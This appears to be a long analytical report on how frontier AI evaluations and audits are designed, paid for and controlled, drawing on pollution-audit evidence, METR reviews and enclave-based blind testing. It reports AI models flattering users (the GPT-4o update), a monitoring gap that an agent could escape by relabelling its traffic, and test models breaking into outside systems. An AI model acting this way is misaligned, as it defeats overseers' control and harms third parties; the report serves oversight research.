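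It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers had doubts, how strongly users preferred the update, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If testers raise vague concerns about most launches, another one is weak evidence. The lack of a sycophancy test is easier to criticise because OpenAI already knew about the risk.

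The case also differs from what the disclosure theory describes, because OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone hid a bad result from the people making the decision. The process didn't produce the relevant result, and good results on other questions made its absence easy to overlook. It would be too harsh here to assume that every missing result was a concealed failure, but treating the missing result as a pass was a worse mistake.

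### Summaries, defaults and deadlines in the review meeting

Reviewers who see only a summary depend on whoever wrote it, and could not have spotted the miscounted answer in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey. A summary's wording can also make a missing test look like a good result. "No evaluation found sycophancy" would have been true of the GPT-4o update, but a hurried reader could easily think OpenAI had tested for sycophancy.

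A better summary would list every test the reviewers asked for in advance, including those marked "not run", and quote the testers' concerns. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date should write it. If the company can't spare such a person, the reviewers can at least ask the testers whether the summary is fair.

The next choice is what happens if the reviewers remain unsure. "Release only if we are 90% sure that the model is safe" and "release unless we are 90% sure that it is unsafe" both sound demanding. They lead to opposite decisions whenever the probability that the model is safe lies between 10% and 90%. The difference is large in the earlier example, with 30 safe models out of 100 and a developer that designs the test:

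| Rule | Models released | Unsafe models among them |
|---|---|---|
| Release only if at least 90% likely to be safe | 33 | 3 |
| Release if at least 50% likely to be safe | 60 | 30 |
| Release unless at least 90% likely to be unsafe | 100 | 70 |

Under the last rule, the developer does best by running no informative test, because the reviewers will approve every model without one. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory implies more generally that a party that already gets what it wants by default can't gain by providing information. Making delay the default gives the developer a reason to produce evidence, but a useful and safe model may then wait while people argue about a small risk.

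According to OpenAI's account, the safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company used evaluations of hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. Reviewers might therefore have seen a bad result on deception without it changing the decision. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

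Whoever decides that an update is minor also decides how much evidence others will see. OpenAI reserves red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and for risky new products. For big launches, it describes its safety testing in public system cards. It had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. OpenAI has since concluded that no launch is really small.

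When only some reviewers have doubts, the result depends on how many objections it takes to stop a release. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a real problem, independently of the others. If one objection is enough, they will stop the release 83% of the time. If it takes a majority, they will stop it only 16% of the time. But a single veto also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound model, a single veto would delay 23% of sound releases, and a majority vote almost none. A sensible compromise is to let one objection trigger further testing but not a permanent refusal.

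The time a developer allows limits how much evidence reviewers can examine. If a transcript takes four minutes to read, one reviewer can read 30 in two hours. If 2% of conversations show a problem, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 30 will show it. In two eight-hour days, the reviewer could read 240 transcripts, and the chance would rise to 99%. A developer that allows only two hours therefore makes it more likely than not that the reviewer will see no problem, even if it selects the transcripts at random.

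The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens when it passes. If the release goes ahead by default, a developer can benefit from delivering a long report the evening before the meeting. Late or unreadable evidence instead delays the release if it must wait until the reviewers have finished. Reviewers can get much of the same protection by starting the review period only when they have received every result on the agreed list.

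## Appointing, paying and scoping an outside auditor

Unlike a developer's own reviewers, an outside auditor doesn't work for the company that wants to release the model, but that company may still choose the auditor, pay the fee, set the questions, fix the deadline and edit the report. The two sides usually agree on these terms in a contract before the work starts, so the terms can affect the findings even if every test is sound.

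### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when these terms change comes from outside AI. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report.

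Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different terms would produce more honest reports. Working with the regulator, they randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Plants under the old terms paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
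- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

If each plant has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who files false readings for ten plants faces an 89% chance that the checkers will visit at least one of them.

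Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had readings repeated at plants under the old terms. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| | According to the auditors | According to the repeat checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old terms | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New terms | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new terms therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. For airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings under the new terms were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Under the old terms, the figures were 73% and 19%.

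Plants under the new terms also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old terms. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

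### What the experiment can and can't support

Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time. The share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

It is much harder to say which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They have weaker evidence for two of them. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new terms. At plants under the old terms, auditors became more accurate soon after one of their readings there was checked. But the researchers did not randomise the start of accuracy pay, and they call the evidence on repeat checks tentative.

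Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking any measurements. The experiment therefore supports the whole package, and a company that adopted only one part couldn't cite the 80% reduction as evidence that its audits were reliable. The results convinced Gujarat's regulator to require random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

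The size of the effect probably doesn't transfer to AI. Gujarat had about 40 active audit firms, a standard way to measure each pollutant, and a regulator that had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has few qualified auditors, and their tests can produce different results for legitimate reasons. Most audits are also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse.

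The same conflict of interest exists in AI, because an auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Repeat checks would also be fairly easy to adopt, since a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model. Randomly assigning auditors is harder when only two or three organisations can test, for example, whether a model helps with biological weapons, but a regulator or insurer could still choose between them so that the developer doesn't.

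### The terms proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
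| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | That the areas examined are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

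They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Stating an audit's level would make it harder for a company to present three weeks of testing as proof that all its work is safe. For example, an AAL-1 audit can find a glaring gap between policy and documentation but could easily miss a model that the company never mentioned.

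Brundage and colleagues say that the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. They acknowledge that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to lead to more work. Other industries treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier AI companies that specialised auditors may find it hard to stay below such a limit. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

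Auditors would also disclose their financial ties. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and other team members would have to declare theirs. Anyone moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Strict rules could exclude much of a small pool of experts, so Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee do a narrow technical job under an independent lead auditor.

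Standard contract terms are meant to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. At present, a developer can negotiate privately with several evaluators and pick the one that accepts the least access or gives the developer the most control over the report. This would no longer work if every contract had the same minimum terms. But the developer could still pick the auditor that judges most leniently, which is the problem that random assignment addressed in Gujarat.

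The auditor would define the metrics and criteria for success, and could widen the investigation if it found something worrying. This matters because a company that designs the test can make approval more likely without hiding any results, as Kamenica and Gentzkow showed. Ideally, the auditor would register the questions and criteria before seeing results. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, but the record would include its objections and the auditor's replies. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would be entitled to assume the worst, as in financial auditing.

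These proposals are plausible, but nobody has tested them on AI companies as Duflo and colleagues tested theirs on factories. Several of the people who made them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and that could gain from more demand for audits. Those organisations would also have to follow the independence rules, so the proposals are less self-serving than they might look.

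### What published evaluations leave out

A reader can judge an audit's terms only if the report describes them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist with six headings:

| Heading | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Expertise and background |
| Scope | What they evaluated and why, and what would make the result out of date |
| Method | How they ran the evaluation and interpreted the scores |
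| Access and resources | Type of access to the model, time, computing power and funding |
| Integrity | Who selected the auditors, who paid them and any conflicts of interest |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can request corrections |

Under each heading, the report should also justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on advanced models, published from 2023 to 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for scope and 1.15 for method, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports gave any details of the auditors' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people recruited to provide a human comparison, not the evaluators. Seven reports described the evaluators' resources, and none specified what change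 to the model would make the findings obsolete.

Many of the 20 reports were developers' own accounts of their models, so the scores don't describe outside audits alone. The scores also measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that admitted and justified having no independent review would get full marks for review. A checklist can therefore reveal bad terms but can't improve them, and readers usually can't verify what the auditor reports.

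Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. Some said evaluators' need for time often conflicts with companies' pressure to release quickly, and several wanted guidance on how long an evaluation should take. Reporting the start and end dates would at least show readers how rushed the work was.

### Recent evaluations by METR

METR's recent reports disclose much more about their terms. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies give it access to models and free tokens (credit for running them). Its terms still varied widely during 2026.

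The broadest exercise was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

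| Evaluation | Time and access | The company's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | One-month window; the most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and other non-public information | Could redact non-public information, but not approve or reject the report |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | API access (sending the model requests remotely) over 10 business days; five tasks | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR signed off the final version |
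| METR, research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |

Anthropic had the most influence over the wording in the second evaluation, and the summary appeared in its own system card. METR approved the final text, so it presumably considered the text accurate, but readers can't see what changed. An October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had even tighter terms. The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

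In the November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's right to redact evidence evidently did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion, but it did prevent outsiders from checking how METR reached it.

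Refusing payment doesn't remove every incentive to be lenient, because METR still needs companies to give it access. METR is unusually frank about this. In the four-company exercise, it let participants withdraw silently, partly to preserve its working relationships, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. An evaluator that didn't depend on the company might have investigated those claims further, though leaving out a weak claim is reasonable.

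*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from control of the models, computing power and funding it needs. Among 12 African evaluation projects, those that had authority over the design but did not control these resources were at most partially independent. The projects faced different problems from METR's, but the distinction applies to both. An evaluator may choose every question and still be unable to repeat the work if a company withdraws access to its model.

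A narrow scope can matter as much as redaction. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the two organisations spent six days on site and took no payment. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and remedies. It could explain what the agents did in those weeks, but a favourable finding would give little evidence of whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

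### Why developers limit auditors

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since an auditor may see methods that took a company years to develop, and may also audit its competitors. Access can also create security risks. A leaked model could be used without its safeguards, and details of how a company blocks misuse could help people get around the blocks.

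Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar secrets. Companies considering a merger let small, isolated teams examine confidential files, and auditors can work on company premises under contracts with penalties for leaks. The public could get a redacted report while the board and, in some cases, a regulator received the full one. That would let someone outside the company check whether the redactions hid a weak argument. Technical methods may also reduce the conflict. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini in which the evaluators hid their prompts from Google and Google hid its confidential code from them.

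Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, given the estimates above, but a smaller company might struggle to pay $1 million for each audit. Audits also take staff time and delay releases. Brundage and colleagues accept that a careful company could fall behind competitors that skip audits, which is one reason they want wide participation. They also suggest matching the level of assurance to the risk, so that a lower-risk system doesn't need the most expensive audit.

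### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers no longer always decide whether anyone examines their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, in which case the developer chooses neither the evaluator nor the questions. But this power to investigate doesn't guarantee an audit of every new model.

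The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for more routine outside evaluation. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and the company appoints the evaluator. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks while the code was still in draft, and the EU's rules were one of only two that called for reporting on auditors' access and resources.

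US rules are less demanding. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

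Licensing could keep out unqualified evaluators, but it would not make the licensed ones independent. Every audit firm in the Gujarat experiment had a certificate from the regulator, and firms paid by the plants they audited still reported far too many readings as legal.

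## Building a review environment that the evaluator controls

A regulator can appoint and pay an auditor who still has to work entirely on the developer's laptops, reading logs that the developer's software selected. To avoid this, the auditor needs an evaluator-controlled environment, a review set-up where the evaluator, not the developer or the model, chooses what to run, sample, display and record.

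### The parts of the environment

| Part | What the evaluator does | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Runs the tests with its own code and settings | The developer picks favourable settings, or repeats a test until the model passes |
| Prompts and samples | Writes or draws them, and keeps them from the developer | The developer trains on the test or supplies its best examples |
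| Complete logs | Records every input, output and action, including failed runs | A filter or summary leaves out the failures |
| Adjustable display | Switches freely between summaries, full transcripts and raw output | Reviewers see only what the developer's layout puts first |
| Concealed order and identity | Assigns both by chance and keeps the key until reviewers have finished | Reviewers favour a position or a company |
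| Tamper-evident records | Sends a fingerprint of each day's records to an outsider | Someone changes the evidence or the verdicts after seeing the results |

An evaluator who has only some of these parts may gain little. For instance, private prompts don't help much if the developer's software selects which answers to record.

Some parts of this environment need no special technology. UMass Chan Medical School's *Assessment Framework*, for AI tools that help train practising doctors, requires evaluators to settle the scenarios, expected responses and scoring criteria before they look at any output. The applicant can check the draft report for factual errors about its system, but that check can't change the criteria or the clinical ratings. For the display, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's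 work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. Any such tool has a default view, but an evaluator with the code can change it.

Complete logs are harder to get than they sound, because a genuine record can cover only part of what happened. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that checked its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A digital signature on such a record would prove that nobody had altered it, but not that it included the whole page. An agent's transcript that stops at a length limit has the same defect. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the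 observation finished, which population it came from, and what the evaluator excluded and why.

### Three places to run the tests

The evaluator can work inside the developer's systems, run the model on its own computers, or use a protected computer that hides each side's secrets from the other.

| | Inside the developer | On the evaluator's systems | On a protected host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, staff and documents | The model itself, including its internal workings, but not the company's practices | Whatever code both sides approve |
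| Security | Secrets stay on the premises, but evaluators may come across unrelated ones | The evaluator has to guard the model and contain what it does | Neither side sees the other's secrets, provided the hardware is sound |
| Cost | Staff time on both sides, and sometimes large computing bills | Computing power and technical staff | A little extra computing, plus engineering and legal work |
| What the developer still controls | Devices, permissions, redactions and possibly notes | Whether to release the model, and which version | Which model to load, whether to approve the code and sometimes the off switch |

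#### Evaluators inside the developer

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They recommend parity of access, meaning evaluators can see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. If an evaluator asks for more, the developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell the evaluator why.

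In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could escape monitoring by changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, to give its traffic a different label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who could only send prompts to the model would have had little chance of finding it. In October, METR reported that it and Redwood Research had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

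Evaluators can work on site and still not control the test. During their earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research could not query the OpenAI model involved. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, and the AI analysis cost roughly $400,000 in API credits.

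The security measures that make embedded access acceptable to a company can also weaken the assessment. Charnock and colleagues list company-managed laptops, escorts, activity logs and rules for storing or reviewing evaluators' notes. They warn that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, or at least its credibility. If the company reads an evaluator's note about a suspected problem before the evaluator tests for it, the company could fix the problem first, and the evaluator would have a reason to write less down next time. It would be safer for an independent third party to hold the notes, and for the company to check only the material that leaves the building.

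Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to be present continuously rather than visit occasionally, because companies change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon become outdated. The US nuclear regulator similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. But evaluators who spend years alongside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having other evaluators who don't work on site review the findings.

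#### Evaluators on their own systems

An evaluator with its own copy of a model can repeat any test, examine the model's internal workings and keep its prompts private. The developer can't withdraw the copy once the evaluator has downloaded it. Getting a copy is straightforward for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. UK AISI used its own hacking tasks and simulated networks to test two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It said it would test a third, Kimi K3, on the same basis once the developer released the weights.

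The evaluator still needs to say which version it tested. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found mixed results for GLM-5.2's safeguards and noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. A good result for the published model therefore doesn't cover modified versions.

Developers of closed models rarely allow this arrangement, because the weights are valuable and a thief could misuse them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark private.

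The evaluator also becomes responsible for containing the model. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test machines had given its models live internet access, and that the models had broken into other organisations' systems. A smaller evaluator could make the same mistake and have fewer staff to notice it. In October 2026 UK AISI published an update on the security of its own tests, including the work it still had to do.

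#### A protected host

The Gemini test in which Google and the evaluators hid their secrets from each other is the best working example of a protected host. It relied on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a computer with an enclave and starts it with software that both sides can inspect.
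2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of that software. Each side checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both over encrypted connections.
4. Each side approves the other's code before it runs. Either side can hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
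5. The enclave runs the test, sends summary scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute tried an early version with nothing secret in it, running GPT-2 on five rows of a public dataset. The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, with private prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the approach mainly as a way to stop a model from seeing the test questions in advance. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%.

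The arrangement replaces trust in the developer with trust in the hardware. Reading the prompts would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to collude, or someone to find a flaw in the system. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. An unrelated cloud company would give evaluators more protection, because it would have less reason to want the prompts. Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, so the evaluator should preferably start it.

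This procedure would need some changes for human reviewers. Summary scores are enough for a benchmark that software can mark, but people judging safety usually have to read the model's answers, so the developer would have to approve code that releases them. The evaluator also can't see the weights, so it needs separate evidence that the company loaded the model its customers use. Otherwise, a company could repeat the Llama 4 problem inside an enclave by submitting a version it never releases.

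The best arrangement depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Only embedded evaluators could have found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, but a protected host is better for secretly testing how a model answers dangerous questions. An evaluator who needs both kinds of evidence may have to use both arrangements.

### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who conducts it, what system they use and what evidence they rely on. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

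| Grade | Who audits | On what system | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI itself or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting as the audited AI | The AI's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, supplier and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed logs whose fingerprints an outsider keeps |
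| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can reproduce | Records made inside hardware that proves what software it ran |

The middle column compares the AI tools the auditor uses with the AI under audit, because related models tend to miss the same faults. The lowest grade counts because a single weakness can produce an undeserved good result. For example, a biased auditor can ignore sound evidence, or the company can delete a failure from the log so that even an honest auditor can't find it.

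Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor to find out whether a company's coding agent deletes files without permission. The auditor works in the company's office. She searches 10,000 sessions using the company's assistant, which runs on the same servers as the agent and uses a different version of the same model. The company's engineers can edit the logs.

The audit gets a 3 for who conducts it, a 1 for the system and a 1 for the evidence, so its overall grade is 1. An audit by a second team inside the company could have received the same grade. If the auditor switches to another supplier's model and her own tools, the system grade rises to 2, but the overall grade stays at 1 because the engineers can still edit the logs. The overall grade reaches 2 only if the agent's software also signs each entry and an outside body keeps the fingerprints. Even then, the company could record a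 false entry unless the agent ran in hardware like the enclave in the Gemini test.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also used assumed values, not measurements, to calculate how well such audits might work for an AI agent that checks invoices. With a regulator-appointed auditor, an independent system and ordinary company logs, the audit would find and report every duplicate invoice the agent had missed. It would also report 86% of cases in which hidden instructions had stopped the agent from raising a warning. But it would never detect an employee rewriting the log, because the calculation assumes that only tamper-evident records can reveal this. That assumption is reasonable if the auditor has no other source.

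The calculation also looks too generous in assuming that an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it finds, and that an in-house team reports 60%. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants reported only about a third as many violations as repeat checks found, though some of the auditors may not have measured properly. If AI auditors behave similarly, who appoints and pays them matters much more than the calculation implies.

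A single overall grade also hides large differences between audits. In the same calculation, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch and report anywhere from 0% to 52% of the faults they are worst at finding. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. Even when all three are high, they don't measure whether the auditor asked the right questions.

### Who can run an evaluation

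Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator's independence depends partly on being able to run and repeat tests. Besides the African projects, they examined three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes. In each, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 test of AI agents. The lead institutes ran those tasks and scored them with their own tools.

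The automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running the models, so a lack of national wealth doesn't fully explain how the work was divided. The published records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

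Some independent work is affordable. A South African team studying sentiment in local languages used its universities' hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a grant to buy about 20 hours of processor time for one study. Adan and colleagues rated both projects highly for independence. In contrast, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a Spanish-led study but had no part in its design or analysis. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the hospitals lacked authority and specialist staff more than computing power.

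Keeping an evaluation going is harder. All 12 African projects relied on time-limited resources, and one benchmark needed free credits or other short-term support from five sources. An evaluator whose credits run out can't check whether the next version of a model has the same fault. Developers that offer free access for a single test could instead commit to several years of renewable access, as Adan and colleagues recommend.

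### The objection that no setting is neutral

The setting still influences reviewers when control moves from the developer to an evaluator, because the evaluator has to choose a question, an order and a default view. In Singapore's multilingual joint test, the participating institutes discussed the categories of harm, but Singapore wrote the guide for applying them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that human overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. They also warn that bad oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

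Evaluators have interests too. METR depends on companies for access, and an organisation known for finding dangers may get more attention and funding when it finds another. Prolific, which recruits people for research, ran a blind comparison of AI models that VentureBeat called vendor-neutral. But Prolific also supplies human data for AI development, so the companies it ranks are potential customers.

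The objection is correct, but it isn't a reason to leave control with the developer. A developer usually benefits from a favourable result and knows its model's weaknesses better than anyone else, so it is better able to design a test that avoids them. It can also refuse to let anyone try a different design. An evaluator may be just as biased, but other evaluators can expose that bias if they have access to the same model and know what the first one did.

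Publishing the design of the review environment is the most obvious safeguard, because readers can then see which choices the evaluator made and argue about them. But publishing everything would expose the prompts, and a developer could then train on them. An evaluator could instead publish its criteria and a sample of prompts straight away, show the full set to a second evaluator, and release the old prompts once it has replaced them. Until that release, the public would have to trust the second evaluator to check the full set.

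Using several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. For n evaluators whose errors have an average correlation ρ,

effective number of independent opinions = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a correlation between judges of about 0.44, at which 100 judges would provide the equivalent of only 2.3 independent votes. The figure may be quite different for human auditors. But auditors who trained at the same few companies and use the same tests probably miss some of the same problems, so a second evaluator with a different background may be more useful than several similar ones.

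Agreement between evaluators is also weak evidence unless they work separately. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint evaluation that combined the expertise of two governments. Two separate reviews would have cost more but shown whether the result depended on who did the testing.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect different results agree on a test and what each result would mean before anyone runs it. A developer and a sceptical auditor could agree in advance on the sample, the pass mark and how to treat unclear cases. Each has a reason to reject a design that favours the other. They may still disagree about the result, and Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. The method also can't represent people who aren't involved. A developer and an auditor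 in California might agree on every detail of a fraud test but overlook scams that Kenyan researchers would have included.

None of these methods can settle what should count as harm, because that is partly a question of values. Two careful teams could read the same transcript and disagree about whether an answer is offensive or just blunt. An evaluator can at least state who wrote the definition of harm and give the same transcripts to a team that would define it differently.

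## Testing whether the setting changed the result

In a sensitivity test, people judge the same items under two or more designs to measure how much an evaluator's choice of question, layout or time limit affects the result.

### Running a sensitivity test

1. Choose at least two defensible designs, meaning designs that a careful evaluator might have used anyway. They should differ in something that could plausibly matter, such as the wording of the question.
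2. Before collecting any judgments, write down the designs, the main result and how large a difference would change the conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends publicly registering the methods and decision rules at this stage and documenting any later deviations.
3. Use the same items in every design and assign raters to designs at random. Otherwise a difference could come from the items or the people, as it could with NVIDIA's two labelling firms.
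4. Publish the result from every design and the spread between them.

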